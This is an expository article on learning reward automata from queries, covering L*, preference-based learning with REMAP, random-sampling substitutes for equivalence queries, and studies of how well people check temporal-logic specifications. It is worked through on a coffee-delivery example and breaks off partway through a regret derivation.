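# Substitutes for equivalence queries when people teach reward automata

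## Reward automata and the question a learner cannot get answered

A reward automaton is a small finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and gives it a score. Researchers use these machines in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to describe tasks with several stages, in which an action counts only if the right things happened before it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing one by hand is laborious and invites mistakes that can lead to unintended robot behaviour. Alternatively, an algorithm can work out the machine from a teacher's answers about particular sequences. The classic algorithms of this kind also need to be told whether their current guess is right about every possible sequence, which no person can answer. Substitutes for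 that answer include random sampling, systematic tests, and trials of an agent trained on the guess, and they differ in which errors they fail to catch.

### Rewards with a memory

In the usual setting, the reward for a step depends only on where the agent is, what it does and where it ends up. Coffee delivery does not fit this because the reward also depends on the agent's earlier steps, which its position does not record. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives a small example on a grid. The agent starts one cell to the right of a coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, walks two cells down into the office and earns 1. If it had walked straight down, it would have reached the same office cell and earned nothing.

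*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) supplies the missing memory with a finite-state machine. This machine is also called a reward machine or finite reward automaton. It reads labels, which are symbols for what happened at each step, such as "picked up coffee". A detector called the labelling function produces them from the raw state of the environment. The detector need not be perfect. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), a sensor that mistakes water for coffee does no harm because the task accepts either drink.

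Formally, a reward automaton has a finite set of states, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for every state and label, and an output function L that attaches a number to every state. Reading a sequence s from the start leads to one state, δ(q₀, s), and the number attached to that state is the score of the sequence so far:

f(s) = L(δ(q₀, s))

This form is called a Moore machine. In their worked examples, Toro Icarte and colleagues instead put the numbers on the transitions (a Mealy machine), so that the reward arrives when something happens. Either form can be converted into the other, but the number of states sometimes changes.

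A reward automaton has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that when episodes have bounded length, every history-dependent reward with finitely many values has a reward automaton that encodes it. Their construction uses a separate state for every step of every possible trajectory, whereas useful automata are much smaller.

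An agent uses the automaton by keeping track of the automaton's current state as well as its own position. Given both, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so standard learning methods apply. Under the resulting policy (the rule by which the agent chooses actions), the agent can turn one way in a corridor when it has coffee and another way when it doesn't.

### The coffee example

Take an office building with four labels: c for picking up coffee, o for entering the office, p for stepping on a plant, and n for nothing of note. The plant stands in for the breakable decorations in Toro Icarte and colleagues' gridworld. The score becomes 1, and stays 1, once coffee reaches the office. A step on the plant before delivery fixes it at 0 for good. Four states are enough:

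| State | Score | after c | after o | after p | after n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | carrying | start | ruined | start |
| carrying | 0 | carrying | delivered | ruined | carrying |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| ruined | 0 | ruined | ruined | ruined | ruined |

So co scores 1, and so does cop, because the plant no longer matters after delivery. Both pco and cpo score 0.

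A learner's hypothesis is the machine it currently proposes. Two wrong hypotheses about this task will serve as examples. The *lax hypothesis* has three states (start, carrying, delivered), and p has no effect in any of them. It gives cpo a score of 1 when the correct score is 0, so cpo is an overvalued sequence. The *strict hypothesis* has four states and differs from the true machine in one transition, because entering the office before fetching coffee leads to "ruined". It gives oco a score of 0 when the correct score is 1, so oco is undervalued.

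A learner could reasonably make either guess. One that fits the smallest possible machine to recorded sequences can easily arrive at the lax machine if no recording contains a step on the plant. The strict machine fits recordings in which every early office visit happened to end in failure. A learner also cannot dismiss early office visits as irrelevant from the outset, because some tasks require them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a task that goes from the office to the coffee machine, back to the office and then to the mail.

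### The L* loop

Most query-based learners of reward automata build on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner asks a teacher two kinds of question, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes along with several others. In the original setting, the teacher has a set of sequences in mind, and the learner uses a *membership query* to ask whether a given sequence belongs to it. For reward automata, the learner instead asks for the sequence's value. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a hypothesis and asks whether it gives the correct value for every possible sequence. The teacher answers "yes" or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the hypothesis and the teacher disagree. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it receives.

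L* stores the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, each column to a suffix, and the cell holds the score of the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with identical rows count, for the time being, as the same state. Before the learner may propose anything, the table has to pass two checks:

- It must be *closed*: extending any prefix by one label gives a row that some prefix in the table already has. Otherwise a transition would lead to an unknown state, and the learner adds the extended prefix.
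- It must be *consistent*: if two prefixes have identical rows, they still have identical rows after the same extra label. Otherwise the two are different states after all, and the learner adds a suffix that separates them.

When both hold, the distinct rows become the states of the hypothesis, and the learner makes an equivalence query.

On the coffee task, the learner's table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty sequence, c, o, p and n all score 0, so the table has one distinct row, and the hypothesis has one state and scores every sequence 0. If the teacher returns co as a counterexample, the learner adds co and its prefix c to the table. The empty prefix and c now have the same row, but appending o gives 0 after the empty prefix and 1 after c. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds o as a second column.

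That produces an odd hypothesis with three states. The prefix cp has the same row as the empty prefix, so in this machine stepping on the plant while carrying coffee leads back to the start. The cup is lost, but a second cup still earns the full score. By now the learner has asked about 23 sequences and received correct answers for all of them. Suppose the next counterexample is pco, to which the hypothesis gives a score of 1. Adding it and its prefixes exposes another inconsistency, because p and the empty prefix have the same row but their rows differ once c is appended to each. A third column, co, distinguishes them.

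| Prefix | empty suffix | o | co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | start |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | carrying |
| co | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | ruined |

The first and fourth rows differ only in the last column. Before the table had that column, the learner's only error was treating them as the same. With it, the learner proposes the true machine, and the teacher truthfully answers "yes" to the third equivalence query.

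The lax and strict hypotheses do not come up in this run. L* can produce them only if the teacher answers membership queries incorrectly, for instance by forgetting about the plant. With correct answers, any column that separates "start" from "carrying" also separates c from cp, so L* never produces the lax hypothesis, in which the plant has no effect on an agent with coffee. The prefix o and the empty prefix have the same future, so they always share a row, which excludes the strict hypothesis.

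The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show why the loop ends. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest correct machine. If that machine has m states, the learner therefore needs at most m equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in m and the length of the longest counterexample.

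### Comparisons in place of scores

*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) draws on studies that found people are worse at answering membership queries than at comparing two sequences. Each comparison carries less information, though. In a *preference query*, the learner asks which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equal.

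L* can run on such answers if each cell of the table holds an unknown instead of a number. The answer "the empty sequence and c are equal" merges two unknowns into one, x. The answer "co is better than c" adds a second unknown, y, and the constraint x < y. The checks for a closed and consistent table depend only on whether cells are equal, so they don't change. At the end, a constraint solver chooses numbers that satisfy the inequalities. If the possible scores are 0 and 1, then x = 0 and y = 1. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents a learner, REMAP, that works this way.

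The learner still asks equivalence queries, and it needs more information from them. In the first table of the coffee run, all five sequences are equal, so comparing them cannot distinguish a machine that always outputs 0 from one that always outputs 1. Hsiung and colleagues' teacher, a program that knows the answer, therefore sends the true score with each counterexample.

### What a "yes" has to cover

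An equivalence query asks the teacher whether the learner's hypothesis is correct on every possible sequence of labels. With four labels, there are 1,398,101 sequences of at most ten steps, and sequences can be any length. More membership queries cannot replace an equivalence query because, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many different targets agree with any finite set of membership answers.

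A program that has the true machine can answer the question easily. It feeds the same labels to the true machine and the hypothesis and records which pairs of states occur together. The true coffee machine has four states and the lax hypothesis has three, so there are at most twelve pairs to check. The sequence cpo reaches the pair "ruined" and "delivered", which reveals the error. Hsiung and colleagues implement their exact equivalence queries with an algorithm of this type, but they concede that it may be infeasible if teacher and learner don't share a representation of the task. A person who teaches a task is in that position almost by definition, since anyone with the correct automaton on paper could give it to the learner.

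Researchers have long doubted that people can answer equivalence queries reliably. Angluin wrote in 1988 that when the teacher is a domain expert, "it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries". *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), which studies compact models of a user's conditional preferences, goes further, saying that users may find even membership queries intrusive and that equivalence queries "do not seem reasonable at all". Equivalence queries are also a problem when the target is an existing piece of software. Fica and Otop (2025) note in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program and an automaton are equivalent, and that practitioners approximate the answer.

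### Three weaker targets

Exact correctness means giving every sequence the right score. A learner may not need that, and three weaker standards are also in use, though they cannot be neatly ranked by strictness.

Hsiung and colleagues define *order-respecting* correctness, under which a hypothesis must rank any two sequences as the true reward does, ties included. In a coffee task, a hypothesis with scores of 0 and 5 in place of 0 and 1 meets this standard. Comparisons alone can't tell a learner which scores are right, because every answer would be the same for both. A correct order is also all an agent needs to find the best policy when there are only two possible scores, but it may not be enough when there are three. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a gridworld in which weak coffee is worth 1 and strong coffee 2. Suppose a hypothesis assigns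 them 1 and 10, and the machine that makes strong coffee works four times in ten, with no time for a second trip. Trying for strong coffee is truly worth 0.8 on average, less than the certain 1 for weak coffee, but it is worth 4 under the hypothesis, so the agent makes the wrong choice even though the order is correct.

A hypothesis is correct on *attainable sequences* if it is right about every label sequence that some behaviour in the given environment can produce. If the plant stands behind a locked glass door, no behaviour produces a p, so the lax hypothesis meets this standard. Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy for such a hypothesis is also optimal for the true automaton, because the two give the same rewards whatever the agent does. If the door is later unlocked, the same hypothesis is wrong, and no amount of earlier data would have revealed the error. Shehab, Aspeel and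 Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, list this as one of the two main difficulties of their setting, since a given environment may never use some of the automaton's transitions.

*Policy-level* correctness is a weaker requirement still. It requires only that the best policy under the hypothesis is truly best. This is usually measured by regret, the true reward lost by following the hypothesis's best policy instead of the truly best one, which must be zero. If several policies tie for best under the hypothesis, all of them must be truly best, or the result depends on which one the agent happens to choose. If the plant is in a corner, well away from the shortest route, the lax hypothesis is wrong on sequences the agent could produce, but the quickest delivery never goes near the plant, so the regret is zero. In the 2024 work on Bayesian inference,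 the inferred automaton contained one wrong transition, in which a step on a decoration turned strong coffee into weak. The best behaviour under it was still to fetch the strong coffee and avoid the decorations.

Such luck also depends on the floor plan. In that work's basic coffee gridworld, the agent slips sideways with a probability of 5% in each direction. If the shortest route passes two cells that each have a plant on one side, the agent has no reason to avoid those cells under the lax hypothesis, and slips ruin almost one delivery in ten (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098). Under the true automaton, the agent would favour a short detour.

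### The cost of a false "yes"

A "yes" to an equivalence query is riskier than a "no". The learner can check a "no" with one more membership query, on the counterexample that comes with it. It has nothing to check after a "yes", which is the only answer that makes L* and REMAP stop and return their current hypothesis. If the teacher in the coffee run had said "yes" at the second equivalence query, the learner would have stopped after 23 correct membership answers with a machine in which trampling the plant on the way to the coffee carries no penalty.

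## People asked to check a formal specification directly

The most direct way to answer an equivalence query is to have a person read the hypothesis. Researchers often present reward automata as readable. *FORM* (2025), for example, says they provide "expressive and interpretable specifications". *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) argues that automata are readable because they handle every symbol in the same way, which lets a reader trace a sequence through the diagram by eye. But tracing one sequence answers only a membership query.

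No published experiment appears to have asked people to check a reward automaton directly. The closest evidence concerns temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen over time, such as "always stay out of the left column" or "eventually reach the flag". A set of these rules resembles an automaton that scores sequences 1 or 0, since every sequence either obeys the rules or breaks them.

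### The capture-the-flag experiment

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first reviewed the literature and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

They then recruited 62 adults, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must avoid stationary red players, reach a flag and carry it home. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and numerical bounds. Blue could follow any plan that obeyed the rules. Participants chose between three answers:

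- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- They are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- They are invalid, because some plan that obeys them loses.

Each participant completed a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases chosen at random from 60. The rules contained 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

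The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but neither format nor complexity had a significant effect on scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

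The experiment suggests that a learner would get little protection against wrong answers by accepting a "yes" only from someone who is sure of it. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident in general, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

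### A tendency to approve

Participants were usually right about valid rule sets, with a large effect size (0.82 standard deviations), but usually wrong about rule sets that allowed blue to lose, with an even larger effect (1.12). Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias. They connect it with older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort. They also suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found one.

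In the coffee task, a reader who does this with the lax hypothesis traces co, sees a score of 1 and approves. To find the error, the reader would have to think of stepping on the plant, and a successful delivery gives no reason to. The reader would approve the strict hypothesis in the same way. Even a perfect participant in the capture-the-flag experiment would have called it valid, because every sequence it scores 1 deserves that score. Participants in that experiment had to judge only whether everything the rules allow is good, while answering an equivalence query also requires checking that the rules allow everything that is good.

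For a learner, this bias is worse than an equal number of errors in the other direction, because it can check a "no" but not a "yes". L* also presents mostly wrong hypotheses, since every hypothesis before the last is wrong. Suppose the person approves each wrong hypothesis with probability a, independently of the others. The learner then gets past k of them with probability

(1 − a)^k

The coffee run had two wrong hypotheses, so if a is one half, the learner reaches the true machine one time in four. With five wrong hypotheses, it does so about one time in thirty. One half is only an illustration, because participants who erred on losing rule sets could have answered either "valid" or "no plan can obey them". A constant a is also a simplification, because later hypotheses are closer to the truth and their errors are harder to spot. Hardly anyone would approve the first hypothesis in the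 coffee run, which gives every delivery a score of 0.

### Making people produce examples

Siu and four colleagues then tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples before answering (Hurley, Paleja et al., 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). They recruited 55 adults for a simpler game, in which a blue player must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rules were longer than before (43 to 97 symbols) but used words such as "always" and "eventually" for the logical operators. Each participant judged ten cases.

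A control group answered without having to draw trajectories. The other two groups had to draw three winning trajectories that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that obeyed the rules before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any trajectory that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
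| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, even after the researchers excluded eight people who gave up on the task. At the overall error rate of 35%, people would correctly reject both of the learner's wrong hypotheses in the coffee run 42% of the time. The 65% average accuracy is not directly comparable with the 45% from the first experiment, because that experiment offered three answers and used a different game.

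The losing trajectory serves as a counterexample, so the feedback group is especially relevant to equivalence queries. No trajectory can obey a valid rule set and lose, so a participant who met the stated requirement could not wrongly answer "invalid". Participants could still wrongly answer "valid", because an invalid rule set can also have three winning trajectories. About a third of this group's answers were wrong, and participants gave up on only eight of 160 questions. If the interface enforced the requirements as described, most of the errors must have been wrong "valid" answers.

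Across all the groups, however, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rule set was valid, so the affirmation bias did not clearly recur. In the group without feedback, when the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that obeyed the rules. This suggests that false approvals arose when participants understood the rules well enough to produce correct examples, but then took those examples as proof that the rules were valid.

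One participant used a method better suited to the question, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program generate and show them.

### Where readers go wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports two sets of surveys on how people misread temporal logic, covering students on a logic course and researchers who already knew the notation. About 23% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers' were wrong when they translated formulas into English, compared with 47% and 28% when they translated English into formulas. This is a point in favour of learning from queries, since it suggests people would do better at checking a machine than at writing one.

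Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked the same people several types of question, this time about sequences that end, as an agent's episodes do. The respondents were two groups of students on an advanced course and the attendees of a research symposium on this logic. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Question | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 | Symposium |
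|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sequence obey the formula? | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| What does this formula mean? | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Do these two formulas always agree? | 7% | 7% | 21% |

The first question corresponds to a membership query. The last comes closest to an equivalence query because it covers every possible sequence, for example by asking whether "always not a" means the same as "not eventually a". Even specialists got about a fifth of these questions wrong, though each had only two possible answers. Participants were short of time and each group had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between judging one sequence and judging all of them.

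Several of the mistakes would lead a reader to approve the wrong hypotheses in the coffee example. When asked to write a formula for "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote one that requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but allows it to have been on any number of times before. The second hypothesis in the coffee run has the same gap, since trampling a plant makes no difference if the agent fetches coffee afterwards. In another mistake, shown in the study's slides, a reader takes "eventually red and eventually green" to mean that red must come first. Someone who makes this kind of mistake may not object to the strict hypothesis, which wrongly forbids visiting the office before fetching coffee.

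People also misread rules that apply repeatedly. One formula in the surveys requires that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. No finite sequence with a red light can satisfy this, because each red light requires another one two steps later. Seven answers missed the repetition. In one of them, the respondent concluded that the sequence only needs to have at least three steps.

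*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results for untrained readers. Its participants had no background in logic, but they could match structured queries about an agent's behaviour with descriptions in English. Some ignored constraints on what the agent did between the start and the end, which was one of the two main causes of error. A reader who does this would miss the error in the lax hypothesis, because that error concerns only what happens on the way.

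These surveys also offer some evidence of the bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers about single sequences and found that correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. The 2022 survey attributes some translation errors to "a kind of confirmation bias" and suggests that people might avoid them if they also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The 2024 experiment with trajectories did not test this suggestion, because participants only had to support the answer they had chosen.

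### Diagrams, games and a person's own wishes

An automaton diagram might be easier to check than a formula because a reader can go through it one transition at a time. The lax hypothesis has only twelve transitions. In one of them, stepping on the plant while carrying coffee changes nothing, and a careful reader would probably object. But L* identifies a state only by its row in the table, so the reader would first have to work out that a certain circle means "carrying".

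Evidence is mixed on whether a better format would help. The capture-the-flag experiment found no significant effect, but *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) reports that purpose-built diagrams raised the share of correct answers from 48% to 63%. Those diagrams showed individual examples that satisfy a specification, not automata. An automaton's size probably matters as well. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (2020) suggests that a five-state automaton may be easier to read than a ten-state one, and adds that readability is best judged separately for each domain.

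Errors in an automaton can also be very small. *Correcting Deterministic Finite Automata for Didactic Feedback* (2026) describes an exercise in which students had to draw an automaton for a given set of sequences. In the most common mistake, which eight students made, the automaton wrongly accepted the empty sequence but was correct on every other sequence. These students were drawing automata, not checking them, but a person answering an equivalence query would have to notice an error that small.

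People have supplied counterexamples to learned automata in at least one working system. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses a language model to answer membership queries about instructions for an agent in Minecraft, such as "sleep at night". When an instruction is ambiguous, a person can correct the resulting automaton. Chen and colleagues used human counterexamples only in demonstrations of such constraints, not when the agent learned skills or in comparisons with other systems. The demonstrations did not test how reliably people find errors. Chen and colleagues also note that their formal guarantees apply to the learned automata and do not certify that an automaton captures the whole instruction.

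The game experiments also differ from teaching because participants judged whether a set of rules would win, not whether it matched what they wanted. They had to learn the game and work out routes from grid coordinates, so some of their errors may have come from planning rather than reading the rules. A person who reads labels such as "coffee" and "plant" does not have to do this and already knows what they want. But winning a game is a simple and precise goal, and Hurley and colleagues expect people to do worse with vaguer ones, such as completing a task safely.

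Human review can catch errors that a formal proof cannot. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 programming problems, each with a formal specification and an implementation. Of these, 22 had confirmed errors, some in the specification and some in the implementation. The review found the errors in 21 problems, and a proof found the other. The review alone caught nine of the specification errors, even though a proof had already shown that an executable test agreed with the faulty specification. Only someone who knew what the program was supposed to do could see the mistake. The study could not measure how many errors the reviewers and the proofs both missed.

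## Random sequences as the test: the REMAP learner

In the temporal-logic surveys, people made fewer mistakes about single sequences than about all possible sequences at once. A learner can use this by drawing sequences at random, finding out the correct score of each, and accepting its hypothesis if none of the scores contradicts it. In *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences*, the first version of their REMAP paper, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) analyse this test for a learner that works from comparisons. In all their experiments, the teacher is a program that holds the true automaton.

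### Sorting, solving and guessing

When new sequences enter the table, REMAP sorts them with quicksort, a standard algorithm, using a preference query wherever quicksort would compare two numbers. It then merges them into the sequences it has already sorted. The constraint solver picks a value for each unknown from a list of possible scores that teacher and learner both know in advance. In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, a table of N sequences took about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences. L* would need 1,000 membership queries for a table of that size.

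The solver sometimes has to guess, as in the first table of the coffee run, where all five sequences tie. If it guesses 1, the hypothesis gives every sequence the full score, and the teacher can return a counterexample as simple as the sequence n, whose true score is 0. The learner then knows the value of the unknown, though it has found no new state. Hsiung and colleagues explain that each new hypothesis has either more states or more known values than the last. REMAP therefore needs at most as many equivalence queries as the number of states plus the number of possible scores, minus one. For the coffee task the limit is five, one more than L* needs.

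### How many sequences are enough

The sampling teacher draws sequences from a fixed probability distribution and compares the hypothesis's score for each with the true score. The first mismatch becomes the counterexample. If all m sequences match, the teacher answers "yes". Angluin worked out this replacement for equivalence queries in the 1980s, and Hsiung and colleagues adapt her calculation to REMAP.

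Suppose the hypothesis has an error rate above ε, meaning that a randomly drawn sequence exposes an error with probability greater than ε. Then m independent sequences all miss the errors with a probability below

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

A learner that runs many checks gives a bad hypothesis many chances to slip through, so the risks of all the checks together must stay below some total d. The calculation allows a risk of d/2 for the first check, d/4 for the second and d/2^k for the k-th. These never add up to more than d, however many checks there are. Requiring e^(−εm) to be at most d/2^k and solving for m gives the number of sequences for the k-th check:

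m_k ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

With probability at least 1 − d, REMAP's final hypothesis has an error rate of at most ε. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The teacher can draw the test sequences from any distribution, but the guarantee covers only sequences from that same distribution. The numbers below are for ε = d = 0.05.

| Check | Sequences | Running total |
|---|---|---|
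| 1st | 74 | 74 |
| 2nd | 88 | 162 |
| 3rd | 102 | 264 |
| 5th | 130 | 510 |
| 10th | 199 | 1,366 |

Increasing confidence takes fewer extra sequences than increasing accuracy. Lowering d from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 78 sequences to each check, whereas halving ε doubles every number in the table.

The published proof also includes the claim that the error rate falls with each new hypothesis. This is not always true, but the argument above does not depend on it. In the coffee run, the first hypothesis gives every sequence a score of 0, which is correct for pco, while the second gives pco the wrong score. Whether the overall error rate rises or falls depends on how the test sequences are drawn. Hsiung and colleagues draw each sequence's length from a geometric distribution, with a 0.2 probability of stopping after each label, and choose the labels uniformly at random. Their sequences have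 five labels on average, and the error rate in the coffee run falls from 14% to 11% between the first two hypotheses. It would rise from 19% to 25% if the average length were ten.

### The cost in human comparisons

The simulated teacher can look up the true score of every random sequence, so each lookup is in effect a membership query. The experiments count only the comparisons that fill the table, not these lookups. With a person who can only compare sequences, the learner would need a reference sequence whose score is already known. In the coffee task, co can be the reference for a score of 1 and the empty sequence for 0. If the hypothesis gives a random sequence a score of 1, the learner asks how that sequence compares with co, and any answer other than "equal" makes the sequence a counterexample.

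This procedure needs one comparison per random sequence. Comparing random sequences with each other would test two at once, but it would miss cases where the hypothesis is wrong about both in the same way, and a mismatch would not show which one has the wrong score.

At ten seconds per comparison, the first check takes 12 minutes and all ten take almost four hours. Most runs would be shorter, because a check stops at its first counterexample. If REMAP forms the same two wrong hypotheses as in the coffee run, it will need about seven random sequences on average to refute the first and nine to refute the second. The third hypothesis is correct, so no counterexample ends its check early, and the person spends most of the effort answering all 102 comparisons.

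Human error makes this last check harder to pass. If 2% of a person's comparisons are wrong, and each wrong one looks like a mismatch, a correct hypothesis passes all 102 comparisons only 13% of the time. Otherwise the learner receives a false counterexample and tries to build a machine that fits it. Asking again about each apparent counterexample would remove most of these false alarms with few extra questions. REMAP assumes a consistent teacher, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

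Some of the sequences would also be strange to ask a person about. In the reward automata that REMAP learns, a label is the set of all the facts that hold at one step, so five possible facts give 32 labels. If all labels are equally likely, each fact holds half the time, so in a typical random sequence the agent would pick up coffee, enter the office and trample a plant in a single step. Such a sequence may be impossible to produce, in which case there is no behaviour to show the person.

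A further difficulty is that REMAP's teacher compares two sequences by their scores at the last step, not by how good they are as a whole. In one example from the paper, b scores 1 and ba scores 0. When a task gives a reward only once, at the moment of success, the teacher must therefore rank a sequence that ends at that moment above the same sequence followed by an idle step, though most people would presumably call the two equally good.

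### What the teacher gives away with a counterexample

In the coffee task, the true score that the simulated teacher attaches to each counterexample adds no information beyond the comparison itself, because a sequence that is worse than co can only score 0. The score matters more when there are more than two possible values. For example, if a delivery can be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a person calls a sequence better than a reference worth 1, its score could be 2 or 3. Comparisons with other references can determine which, but only if the learner already has a reference with the right score. The first time a score appears, someone has to supply the number, which is the kind of answer that preference queries were meant to spare people from giving.

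Hsiung and colleagues describe weaker feedback, such as a teacher who reveals only that the hypothesis's score is wrong or that the right score is in some smaller set. Each counterexample then rules out fewer hypotheses. Their proofs and experiments use strong feedback, so it is unclear how many more checks REMAP would need with a teacher who only compares sequences.

### Fourteen tasks in two gridworlds

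The experiments cover 14 tasks, four in OfficeWorld and ten in CraftWorld. In OfficeWorld, an agent might have to bring coffee and mail to a room or patrol between several rooms. CraftWorld is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. Earlier researchers had written the automata for these tasks by hand, and six of the CraftWorld automata were ambiguous about what happens when two facts hold at the same step. The REMAP team had to repair those six before a teacher could use them.

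With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct automaton every time. With the sampling teacher, it ran 100 times on each task at each of several sample sizes, including 25 and 500 sequences per check. The sample size stayed constant within each run, although the formula prescribes one that grows with k. Even so, 500 sequences per check guarantee an error rate of about 1% or less with 95% confidence if a run has at most ten checks.

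The team measured how often the learned automaton matched the true one, and this fraction approached 1 on all 14 tasks as the number of sequences per check grew. They counted a match when the two automata agreed on every sequence in a large test set, which does not prove equivalence. The test set was harder to pass than the checks because it contained both random sequences and sequences that follow the transitions written into the true automaton, including long chains that random sampling would rarely hit. It had about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the six largest.

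REMAP adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table. Filling the table took considerably more preference queries with the sampling teacher's random counterexamples than with exact ones.

To measure regret, the team trained agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on the true automaton and on each learned one. They then compared the average reward per step after the policies had stopped improving. Regret approached 0 on every task as the checks grew. But an automaton that matches the true one has no regret by definition, so this result largely follows from the rising share of matches and is weak evidence about the regret of a slightly wrong hypothesis. The description also doesn't make clear whether the rewards counted for policies trained on learned automata came from the true automaton or the learned one. Only the true automaton's rewards would give a proper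 measure of regret.

### The coffee hypotheses under two samplers

The errors a random check catches depend heavily on how the teacher draws the sequences. For example, the teacher might draw uniformly from the 64 sequences of exactly three labels. The lax hypothesis, which ignores the plant, is wrong about two of them (cpo and pco), and the strict hypothesis, which forbids entering the office before fetching coffee, is wrong about one (oco). Both error rates are within a tolerance of 5%, so the PAC guarantee allows REMAP to return either hypothesis.

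The next table compares this sampler with the geometric one from the REMAP experiments. It includes the second hypothesis of the coffee run, in which a second cup makes up for a trampled plant. "Passes" is the probability that a check of 74 sequences finds no error.

| Hypothesis | Error rate, three labels | Passes | Error rate, geometric length | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 3.1% | 10% | 17.4% | under 0.0001% |
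| Strict | 1.6% | 31% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Second cup | 1.6% | 31% | 11.1% | 0.02% |

Under the geometric sampler, the lax hypothesis almost certainly fails the test. Longer sequences are more likely to include a plant that it doesn't account for, and once it has wrongly recorded a delivery, it stays wrong for the rest of the sequence. The strict hypothesis remains within the tolerance because many sequences with an early office visit never lead to a successful delivery anyway.

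Like L*, REMAP can reach the lax or the strict hypothesis only if the person gives wrong answers. If the person forgot about the plant while filling the table, random testing would help little, because they would probably forget about it during the test too. The second-cup hypothesis is the more realistic danger, since it arises even when every answer is right.

### A low error rate can hide a large regret

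The PAC guarantee concerns random sequences, but an agent looks for the behaviour that the hypothesis rewards most and repeats it. Suppose the plant stands in a narrow corridor between the coffee machine and the office, and walking around it takes longer. An agent that has learned from the lax hypothesis and prefers short routes will produce cpo on every trip. A hypothesis with an error rate of 3.1% on three-label sequences is therefore wrong on every trip, and the agent gets none of the reward.

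A short calculation shows which errors matter. Let J(π) be the average true score of an episode under policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average score that the hypothesis would give it. If π* is the truly best policy and π̂ the best one under the hypothesis, the regret can be split into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

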